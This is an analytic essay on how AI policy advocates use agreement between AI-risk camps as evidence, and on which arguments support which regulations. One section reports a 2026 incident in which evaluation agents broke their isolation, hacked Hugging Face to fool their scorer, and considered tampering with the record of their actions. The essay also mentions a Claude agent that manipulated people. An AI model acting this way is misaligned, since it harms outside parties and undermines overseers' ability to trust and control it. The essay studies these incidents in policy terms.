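The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is 3 in this example, so even odds become 3 to 1. If the legislator had started at 10%, her odds of 1 to 9 would have become 3 to 9, and her credence would have risen only to 25%.

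Suppose the advocate showed the sceptic a draft, asked what he disliked and rewrote it until he agreed. The sceptic would probably have ended up agreeing whether or not the claim was true. Say he has a 90% chance of agreeing if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, he would accept 90 and 80, so his agreement should raise a reader's credence only from 50% to 53%. His signature looks the same whether or not the wording was revised to win him over, so the reader has to ask how the advocate arrived at it.

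His refusal would be stronger evidence. With the original wording, he refuses 40 true claims and 80 false ones, so a refusal should lower her credence to 33%. With the revised wording, he refuses 10 true claims and 20 false ones, which also gives 33%. In this example, rewriting the text has made his assent almost useless as evidence but left his refusal as informative as before.

A revised argument may also deserve more credence than the original if the advocate removed a false premise that the sceptic had objected to. But the legislator can see this improvement by reading the new version, and she would count it twice if she raised her credence again because the sceptic had stopped objecting. Revision can also make a claim more probable only by weakening it. "AI could one day help a criminal" is almost certainly true, but it gives her little reason to pass a law.

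An advocate can make agreement just as uninformative by putting the same argument to more people. Suppose she sends it to ten sceptics who each independently accept 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Even if the claim is false, there is an 89% chance that at least one will accept it. If she tells the legislator only that a leading sceptic agrees, the legislator's credence should again rise from 50% to about 53%. If she also admitted that the other nine had rejected the argument, that credence should instead fall below 1%.

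Open letters have this problem too if their drafters choose the wording partly to win signatures, as seems to have happened with "Pacing the Frontier". The CSET workshop was a better test because its participants had set out to find disagreements.

An AGI sceptic who accepts the misuse uplift argument has conceded nothing, because the argument doesn't need AGI, though people often treat a sceptic's agreement as an admission. His opinion should count only as much as his knowledge of biology or crime warrants. Narayanan and Kapoor are a more interesting case, because they used to be more dismissive of misuse risks than they are now. If new evidence persuaded them, a legislator who hasn't seen it should raise her credence. If she has already seen it, she should raise her credence by less, because she learns only how two careful people interpret it.

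### When many people agree

Even if one person's agreement is weak evidence, the agreement of many people might be strong evidence. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. He imagined people voting on a question that has a correct answer. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are independent, so one voter being right doesn't change the chance that another is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it follows that a majority vote is more likely to be correct in a larger group, and that its chance of being correct approaches 1 as the group grows.

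For example, suppose three people each have a 70% chance of being right. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such people, the figure is 92%. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more people of the same kind lowers that further.

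Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make them independent in Condorcet's sense, because they may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. If a shared influence misleads one voter, it probably misleads others too.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows how much it matters whether jurors vote independently. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the jurors were independent in the way Condorcet assumed, you could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

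In Dietrich and List's model, adding jurors helps the group interpret its evidence correctly, but it can't fix misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that an ideal observer would get the right answer from the same evidence. Even a unanimous jury, whatever its size, may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much certainty the law requires.

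Suppose a report on AI has an 80% chance of pointing towards the truth, and each reader has a 70% chance of interpreting it correctly. A single reader is right if she interprets a good report correctly or misinterprets a misleading one, which happens 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). In a very large group, the majority will almost certainly interpret the report correctly, so it will be right 80% of the time, however many more readers join. By contrast, if several hundred people were each independently right 62% of the time, their majority would almost certainly be right.

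People who discuss AI and biological weapons often rely on the same few studies. A legislator, a journalist and a sceptic may all conclude from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that chatbots give amateurs little help. If that is no longer true of newer models, all three will be wrong. Their agreement is some reason to think they have understood the trial, but it isn't three independent pieces of evidence about today's models.

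### Agreement between rivals

People with opposed outlooks are less likely to make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats diversity as a form of independence, since people who reason differently and draw on different sources are less likely to share mistakes. Occasionally, their mistakes even tend to occur on different questions.

Suppose two people each accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true before learning that both accept it. If the two always agree because they share an outlook, the second person's agreement adds no evidence, and the listener's credence should rise to 70%. If they judge independently, they both accept 49% of true claims and 9% of false ones, so it should rise to about 84%. If the false claims that attract one tend to put off the other, they might both accept 45% of true claims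 and only 5% of false ones, which should raise it to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why agreement can be stronger evidence when it comes from people with opposing outlooks.

For example, Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology," published a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team in which both camps accept that nobody has solved alignment. A habit of exaggerating what AI will do might explain why the *AI 2027* team believes this, but not why Narayanan and Kapoor do. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than either camp's opinion alone.

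The two camps could still agree because of biases they share. Both depend on what AI companies publish about their own systems, so an error there could mislead everyone. They also wrote the essay together. Discussion gives each person more information, but it makes their sources more alike, so a legislator shouldn't count the finished essay as six independent opinions. She would learn more from what each of them believed before they started talking.

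Agreement is sometimes evidence against what people agree on. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing what the other drew. An observer then asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even.

Someone who draws a black ball will assume the other person probably did too, and will say "even", because zero white balls is an even number. Someone who draws a white ball will assume it is the only one, and will say "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white. Two is even, so both are wrong, though neither reasoned badly. If each heard the other's answer, both would change their minds.

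Something similar could happen with AI incidents. Suppose AI systems rarely escape from tests, and a regulator asks the safety teams at two companies how many escapes the two companies have had in total this year. A team that has seen none will guess none, and a team that has seen one will guess that it was the only one. If both teams answer "one", each has seen a different escape, so the regulator should conclude that there have been two and that the answer the teams agree on is wrong.

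### Spurious unanimity

Unanimous support for a measure can rest on contradictory beliefs, even when nobody has secret information. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

His own main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it if the people of the poorer country agree. Some of them want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring enough trade and new technology to sweep it away. The rest treasure that way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, but at least one group will be disappointed. Mongin argues that their unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build it. (It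 gives no reason to refuse either, since the two groups' reasons simply conflict.)

A licensing rule for AI could win support in the same way. Suppose one party is 90% sure that AGI is coming. It thinks the rule would bring dangerous systems under control if AGI comes, but would needlessly burden ordinary businesses if it doesn't. The other party is 90% sure that AGI isn't coming. It thinks the rule would provide a cheap certificate that reassures customers if AGI doesn't come, but would hand enormous power to a few licensed companies if it does. The table gives invented values for each party's gains and losses.

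| | If AGI comes | If AGI doesn't come | Expected value at its own credence | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party that expects AGI | +10 | −20 | +7 | −5 |
| Party that doesn't expect AGI | −20 | +10 | +7 | −5 |

The first party expects to gain 7 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20), and the second party expects the same with the outcomes reversed, so both vote for the rule. But if they averaged their credences, each would think AGI 50% likely and expect to lose 5 (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20).

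The choice of 50% doesn't matter much. The first party expects to gain only if the chance of AGI is above two thirds, and the second only if it is below one third, so no shared credence would make both want the rule. Whatever happens, one of them gains 10 and the other loses 20. If their gains and losses are comparable, an outsider who knows nothing about AGI can tell that the rule will do more harm than good.

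This can happen even when everyone is rational and can defend their own view, as Mongin assumes. The problem is how the reasons are distributed across the group, so checking each party's reasoning separately won't reveal it. A better test is to ask each party whether it would still support the rule if the other party were right about AGI. Both parties here would say no. An advocate and a sceptic who both want companies to report serious incidents might both say yes, because each would find the reports useful whichever of them was right.

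Mongin distinguishes the claim that a shared preference shows what is best for a society from the democratic principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. He thinks spurious unanimity is a problem for that principle too, but not a serious enough one to call the principle into question. The licensing rule might therefore be a legitimate law, even though the vote for it gives an outsider no reason to think it a good one.

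### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Even stating what a group believes can be hard. Suppose three members of a committee agree that a new law on AI and biological weapons is justified if and only if two premises are both true.

| | Chatbots give amateurs help they can't get elsewhere | Developers' safeguards will fail | The law is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
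| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a group can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each member's views are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this problem, called the discursive dilemma, with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both that there was a valid contract and that he broke it. If the judges vote on those two questions separately, he has to pay, but if they vote directly on whether he is liable, he doesn't.

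Adding a third premise can make the conflict worse. List and Pettit also imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three vote against. An advocate who polled them only on the premises would report that two out of three accepted each one, although nobody accepted the conclusion.

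*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List) describes the reverse case, in which legislators all want to protect a natural habitat but disagree about why. Legislators could likewise all support a law that makes AI developers report serious incidents, each for a different reason that they think is enough to justify it.

| | It will help to catch criminals | It will give warning of AI systems escaping control | It will stop firms hiding faults from customers | The law is justified |
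|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a three-member committee unanimously passes a law that each member supports for a different reason. If the committee tried to add a sentence explaining why, two members would vote against every version. A similar split could easily arise in a large legislature. If each of three reasons appeals to 30% of members, independently of the others, about 66% will accept at least one (1 − 0.7³) and vote for the law, though 70% reject any given reason.

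This agreement holds up better than the one on the licensing rule when members pool their credences, because the three reasons don't contradict each other and any one is enough. Suppose each member gives 90% to their own reason and 10% to each of the other two, and the reasons are treated as independent. Each member is then 92% sure that the law is justified. If they averaged their credences, each reason would get about 37%, and they would still be about 75% sure that at least one was right. So whether the reasons can all be true together matters more than whether people have different ones.

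Whether to trust a group's vote on a conclusion or its votes on the premises depends on which its members judge better. In List's example, each person is right 65% of the time about each of two premises. When both premises are true, each person has only a 42% chance (0.65²) of accepting both, so a large group voting on the conclusion will almost always reject it, even though it is true. Voting on each premise would almost always give the right answer, provided that the members judge independently.

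In another of his cases, the board of a space agency has to decide whether a shuttle is safe. Each expert can usually tell when something is wrong, but can't reliably say which part is faulty. If the board votes on the parts one at a time, it may clear every part of a dangerous shuttle, so it should vote on the shuttle as a whole.

People who have watched AI agents break out of several tests may be like those experts. They can tell that the controls aren't working without agreeing on the cause, and their agreement that the controls aren't working is good evidence. But nobody has had practice judging whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, so the number of people who accept that conclusion is probably less informative than what people who have studied each premise think of it.

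### What the agreement supports

An advocate who cites an agreement should therefore say which claim it supports. The two camps in the joint essay both accept that nobody has solved alignment. Their agreement is evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show that any particular measure would help.

Agreement on a measure can be evidence for the measure without being evidence for any of the arguments behind it. Suppose an AGI sceptic votes for incident reporting because he worries about crime, and would still vote for it if he came to expect AGI. His vote is a reason to think the law is useful. An advocate who votes for it because she fears an AI takeover can't count him as a supporter of the takeover argument, which he may think is nonsense, and he can't count her vote as agreement that crime is the main danger.

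Some agreements are not evidence for either a claim or a measure. The vote for the licensing rule is an example, because each party would oppose the rule if it believed the other's forecast. A text that its drafters kept rewriting until everyone signed may be another, since people would probably have signed it whether or not it was true.

Who is agreeing also matters. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) discusses three judges who all think a defendant shouldn't pay damages, even though a majority of them accepts each of the three premises that together would make him liable. Nehring argues that a unanimous preference carries a lot of weight when the people share a self-interest in the outcome, but much less when they share responsibility for a decision. On this view, three friends can choose a restaurant simply because they all want to go there, but three judges who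 agree still owe the injured person a decision based on good reasons.

Like the judges, legislators who regulate AI mostly decide about risks to other people, although they have some self-interest in the result because a catastrophe would affect them too. A unanimous committee vote is therefore a poor substitute for checking the premises.

### Reasons that citizens can accept

A defender of widely acceptable arguments might reply that a legislature both tries to find out what is true and makes rules that people have to obey, so it owes them reasons they can accept. This idea comes from the literature on public reason. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls argues that free institutions normally produce conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. Citizens can't expect to agree on the basis of these, so when they settle fundamental political questions they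 need to consider what reasons they may reasonably give one another.

This requirement seems so pressing because the state can coerce people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, people who accept it hold that the state must be able to justify its coercive power to all members of the public with good reasons. A scientist can publish a theory that most people reject because nobody goes to prison for disagreeing with it, but people who reject a legislator's ban on a technology can be imprisoned for breaking it. Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection to acting on controversial forecasts belongs to this tradition.

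If the reply is right, an argument that AGI sceptics can accept has an advantage over an equally probable one that they can't. But that advantage concerns what the state may do to people, and is not a reason to think the argument's conclusion is more likely to be true.

An advocate also can't show that her argument meets the requirement just by getting people to agree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that reasonable acceptability is supposed to lie somewhere between actual consent and truth. Someone who supports a law only because a story about terrorists frightened him has consented to it without being given a good reason. Rejecting a law without looking at the evidence doesn't show that it is unjustified. The entry also raises the question of whether anyone can give a coherent account of this middle ground, citing Raz and Enoch.

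It is also unclear how far citizens must share their reasons. List describes two extremes. At one, citizens need only agree on a policy and can keep their reasons private, as in an incompletely theorized agreement. At the other, the group must also decide on its reasons and defend them publicly, partly so that a majority can't act on a passing emotion. He places Rawls's view between the two. The incident-reporting law that Ana, Ben and Carla support would be acceptable at the first extreme but not the second, because they can't agree on any public reason for it.

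But the takeover argument may not be what Rawls wanted to keep out of politics. He was worried about religious, philosophical and moral doctrines that people can't be expected to give up. People who dispute the takeover argument mostly disagree about forecasts and causes, so an advocate can show a sceptic her evidence without asking him to change his religion or his morals. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the evidence is much too weak to justify restricting anyone. They may be right, but they would be objecting to the quality of the evidence, and the advocate can't answer that by finding more people who agree with her.

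## Choosing measures when disputed premises have been left out

Suppose a couple's roof leaks and a storm is forecast for tonight. The wife argues that they should therefore pay a roofer to come today. Her husband distrusts forecasts, so she leaves out the storm and argues only from the leak. He agrees that the roof needs mending and books someone for next week. He has agreed, but to a different conclusion, and the bedroom will still flood if the storm comes.

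Dropping a premise usually weakens the conclusion. For example, "mend the roof today" depends on two premises, that the roof leaks and that a storm is coming, while the leak alone supports only "mend the roof at some point". An argument can become more credible by losing a premise, but often only because its conclusion is weaker.

Robust conclusions are the exception, because they don't depend on the disputed premise. If the only roofer in town were free today but not again until spring, the couple would hire him today whatever they thought of the forecast.

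### Which argument supports which measure

An advocate who replaces the takeover argument with the misuse uplift argument will probably lose some of the measures she wanted. The table gives a rough judgement for six common measures.

| Measure | What it involves | Misuse uplift argument | Takeover argument | Which argument it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Developers check who may use their most capable models | Supports it | Gives it little support | Misuse |
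| Safeguards against misuse | Models refuse dangerous requests, and developers look for suspicious users | Supports it | Gives it little support | Misuse |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell the government about serious incidents | Supports it | Supports it | Either |
| Outside audits | Independent experts examine developers' systems and precautions | Supports it | Supports it | Either |
| Limits on internal use | The law restricts what developers do with their own models, for example in AI research | Gives it little support | Supports it | Takeover |
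| A pause in training | Developers stop training more capable models for a time | Supports it only with extra premises | Supports it | Usually takeover |

Reporting and audits can serve both arguments partly because both concern the same few companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the most sophisticated AI systems, which it says five to ten American firms produce. It lists dangers of both kinds, including help with biological weapons and a tendency to deceive developers during training. An auditor inside one of these firms could look for both but would need different tests for each.

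Limits on internal use are harder to defend without the takeover argument, because they restrict a company's own researchers rather than criminals. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. One aim is to delay when an AI system could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to the next system. AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little. That seems optimistic, because a sceptic could still object to denying researchers their best tools and to having auditors examine how each company uses its models.

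The misuse argument can be part of the case for a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances, and it gives misuse as a reason alongside human extinction and instability between countries. But justifying a pause on the grounds of misuse requires the further premises that new models would help attackers much more than existing ones do, and that safeguards and other defences would be inadequate. The proposed agreement would preserve access to current AI applications, so it would do little to prevent crimes that people can already commit with them.

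A pause might even make present misuse easier. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project describes, companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. They couldn't train new models, but they would have more capacity to sell, and some of the customers might be criminals. This pause would therefore be a poor choice for a legislator who wants to reduce misuse.

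### Openly released models

Two people can accept the same premise and still want different measures. Some developers publish their AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Some people want to restrict these releases because of the risk of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI poses misuse risks, but they oppose the restrictions.

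The case for restriction starts from the fact that a developer can't take back published weights. If a company offers a model only through its own website, it can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and add safeguards later. None of this works on a copy run at home by someone who can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. If only a few organisations hold the most capable models, governments can monitor them. Even a short delay in releasing weights gives hospitals and software companies time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

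In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor first reply that safeguards inside a model can't do much against a determined attacker. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model doesn't have. Someone who asks for a persuasive email might be selling shoes or trying to steal a password, and a model that can't tell which must either help thieves or refuse honest users too. They would rather stop the fraud later, with email filters, browser warnings and staff training, and would likewise screen orders for dangerous biological materials.

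They also argue that defenders need capable models. Google, for example, added language models to its automated tests of open-source software and found security problems that attackers might otherwise have exploited. If the law kept such models from the public, well-funded attackers could train their own, but many defenders couldn't. Everyone would also depend on a few companies' models, so one flaw could affect thousands of products at once.

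In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor added an argument about enforcement. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet controlling them has taken decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known. They estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on researchers' freedom to move between countries. They compare this to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software. Courts and officials later rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

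Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim the alternative is painless. When the internet was new, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much delay a restriction can buy and who benefits more from open access. The gap of a few months may not be fixed. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies can steal American models or train their own on the outputs, so slowing the leaders would slow the followers too. Who benefits more from open access probably depends on the danger. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect people exposed to a new virus that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's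 case looks strong for fraud and weaker for pathogens, where much depends on whether suppliers catch dangerous orders. A legislator could reasonably leave most models open and restrict the few that would help most with biology.

Her choice also depends on the premise she left out. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known AGI sceptics, sort measures to improve resilience into four groups. They expect three of the groups, which include early warning systems, more expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers, to help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth group, which includes open releases, helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing this group cautiously and being ready to change course, so even they don't think a policy on open models can ignore the takeover argument entirely.

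### When no malicious user was needed

The misuse argument assumes that someone wants to do harm. Events in the summer of 2026 tested what a policy based on that assumption would miss.

After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face in July, the company let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found during six days on site at OpenAI, which shared more than a thousand transcripts with them. OpenAI didn't pay them for the assessment. It could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

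OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

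*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one, a Claude agent manipulated people during cybersecurity testing that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. The analysis stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did to real systems.

Neither access controls nor looking for suspicious customers would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to the company that made them and there was no customer. A reporting law that covered only crimes committed with AI might not have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

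Some measures against misuse would still have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences such as better cybersecurity also protect against misaligned AI, since a well-protected company is harder to break into whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI system that another organisation is testing. A policy based only on misuse would have missed this incident if it concentrated on malicious users, but would have given some protection if it concentrated on defending their targets.

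The incident also gives the takeover argument some support. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. People who accept the takeover argument have long predicted that AI systems would gain access and resources as a means to some other goal, and in this incident that goal was only a test score. This is a reason to give more credence to Carlsmith's premise that building safe systems is much harder than building unsafe ones that look attractive.

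It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many moved on from Hugging Face when it didn't help them. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that considered altering their records were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. The damage was also far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor might add that the evaluation served its purpose. They argue that a system has to behave well in less important settings before anyone trusts it with important ones, so bad behaviour should lead to a redesign. OpenAI did discover its agents' misbehaviour before giving them control of anything vital. But the misbehaviour harmed another company, so the evaluation itself wasn't a safe setting.

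Well-informed people still disagree about how alarming the Hugging Face incident is. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that it should put security leaders on alert, though not for the reasons OpenAI gave. These readings are compatible, since OpenAI's precautions were too weak and the agents did something remarkable once they got past them.

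More investigation could narrow the disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training caused such behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would be reassuring to learn that they would have stopped short of hurting people. But if they would have done almost anything for a passing score, a sceptic would have to explain why a more capable system would be safer.

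An advocate can already use these incidents to argue that, because AI agents sometimes break into other people's computers without anyone telling them to, developers should have to isolate their tests and let outsiders check the precautions. This new argument doesn't assume a terrorist or AGI, and the incidents have shown that its main premise is true. It also supports some limits on internal use, which the misuse argument hardly does. But it doesn't justify making researchers wait nine months to use a new model, and certainly not a pause of many years. An advocate of those measures still needs premises about much more capable systems.

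### Likely small losses and unlikely large ones

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 60% chance that misuse will cause a loss of 1 unit, and a 5% chance that a takeover will cause a loss of 100 units. (A unit could be a certain number of deaths, and all these figures are invented.) The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

Misuse: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Takeover: 0.05 × 100 = 5

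Misuse is twelve times as likely, but its expected loss is only about an eighth as large. If she acts only on dangers that will probably happen, she will ignore the larger expected loss.

She can also calculate the probability of takeover at which the two expected losses are equal, which is 0.6% because 0.006 × 100 is 0.6. This is useful when nobody trusts the exact figure, since she only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 0.6%. But even that can be difficult, because the superforecasters' two estimates for Carlsmith's premises, 0.2% and 1%, fall on opposite sides of it.

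Whether a measure is worth having depends on how much it reduces the expected loss and what it costs, not just on how large the loss is. A programme that halves the chance of misuse saves 0.3 units, as does one that reduces the chance of takeover from 5% to 4.7%. If nobody knows how to achieve that reduction in the chance of takeover, the money is better spent on misuse. But if a programme halved the chance of misuse and raised the chance of takeover from 5% to 5.5%, it would save 0.3 units and lose 0.5, and someone who left takeover out of the calculation would count it as a success.

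Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on such calculations. They point out that no record or model supports the probabilities, and that even the direction of a policy's effect is uncertain, because restricting AI could make a catastrophe more likely. The size of the loss also depends on people's values. Someone who counts every person who might ever live will consider extinction so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. If the 100 in the example were a million, a takeover would have the larger expected loss at any probability above 0.00006%.

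The best reply is that some decisions can't wait for better numbers. The AI Futures Project argues that risk assessments have to look forward, because nobody can learn from an irreversible mistake. It suggests giving outside assessors the same access as a company's employees and averaging the assessors' estimates of the danger. The government might then require each company to keep its existential risk below, say, 1% a month. That is far more than regulators tolerate elsewhere. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the total risk would be about 42%.

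The proposal acknowledges that such assessments are subjective, that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a malicious government could abuse the system. Averaging the assessments doesn't solve the problem. If one assessor says 10% and another says 0.01%, the average is about 5%, so the more worried assessor has effectively made the decision. The reply shows only that a legislature may have to act without reliable probabilities.

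Another approach is to say in advance what evidence would justify a costly law. The policy writer Dean Ball describes doing this in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. He opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He suspected that AI models would soon create new biological and cybersecurity risks, but he wasn't confident enough about when or in what form. He said publicly that he would change his mind if models became better at reflecting on their work and correcting their mistakes. OpenAI then released o1, which he concluded could do this, and a year later he supported a successor bill, SB 53.

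Ball favors waiting because laws are hard to change once they are in force. SB 1047 would have applied to models above a certain amount of training computation, and he thinks that threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulating now but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) also looks for measures that people are unlikely to regret.

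Waiting for a signal works if the signal comes well before the harm. Ball's signal did, but if AI research sped up suddenly, a year's delay might be too long. The preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend would shorten that delay, so it is worth more to people who expect fast progress.

### Whether to say what worries you most

Many people who campaign for AI laws mainly fear an AI takeover. Some talk about misuse instead, because they expect legislators to find it more persuasive. Is this sensible, and is it honest?

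The case for leaving out disputed premises is that members of a coalition don't need to share each other's deepest worries. Advocates who believe that criminals will misuse AI aren't lying when they say so, and legislators who vote for incident reporting will get the law they were promised. Campaigners on other issues routinely choose the reasons that suit their audience. If naming extinction would make half the committee stop listening, insisting on it might lose the vote, even if it satisfied an advocate's conscience.

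Nate Soares argued against leaving out disputed premises in MIRI's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of her views and take those views less seriously.

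Soares also thinks that a mild proposal can make a serious warning look suspicious. He describes SB 1047 as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports, and asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose that. He quotes Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who objected to AI regulation because it might help China or protect large companies from competition. He concludes that politicians saw such bills as ordinary regulation of a growing industry because nobody had told them clearly that the danger was extinction.

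A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from his: the bill was slightly too controversial, and a weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the evidence fits both views. Other people's accounts don't settle the question. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who opposed the bill thought the government was exceeding its authority, because its justifications didn't convince anyone who didn't share the bill's unstated premises. That partly supports Soares, since opponents evidently noticed the premises anyway. But stating them might only have given these opponents something more definite to reject. And Ball changed his mind because of a new model rather than because anyone spoke more frankly.

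Soares's newer evidence is the praise that he and Yudkowsky received for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. His friend said that the endorsements were slightly changing their view of what people in Washington would accept, but that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Soares also reports that most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book privately wouldn't do so publicly. The evidence therefore suggests that bluntness can get people to listen, but doesn't yet suggest that it can win votes.

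An advocate can leave out a reason without hiding it. She can present the misuse argument first because it is the one her listener accepts, and still answer truthfully if he asks what worries her most. She would mislead him if she denied her fear of takeover or privately thought the misuse argument was weak. He would also have good reason to feel misled if she planned to use a misuse law as the first step towards a pause he would oppose.

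An advocate who leaves out her main reason for a law also creates practical problems. Legislators who hear only about criminals will write a law about criminals, and it may not cover what developers do with their own AI agents. The law will also depend on evidence that she doesn't really care about. If a better laboratory trial showed that chatbots give amateurs no useful help, an opponent could ask for the law's repeal. She would then have to defend a claim she no longer believed, or introduce the takeover argument late, to people who would wonder why she hadn't mentioned it before.

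### Where the common ground ends

In July 2026 several of the people behind *AI 2027* proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents this plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted decisively. Instead, companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly, and disclose everything except their models' weights.

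Narayanan and Kapoor agree with parts of the plan. In Asterisk, they had already agreed with three members of the group that information about AI capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly. They also favour more international cooperation. They might well support a plan that consisted only of transparency measures.

The case for the delay, by contrast, depends on the forecast that the two camps dispute. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. Ten more years of preparation could be enormously valuable if that is right, but would mostly hold back useful technology if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor already worry that society will be slow to realise the benefits of AI, and they doubt that governments could enforce limits on who can build powerful systems. The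 misuse argument can't replace that forecast, because a legislator who fears only criminals has little reason to ask China for a slowdown when she could fund better screening at home.

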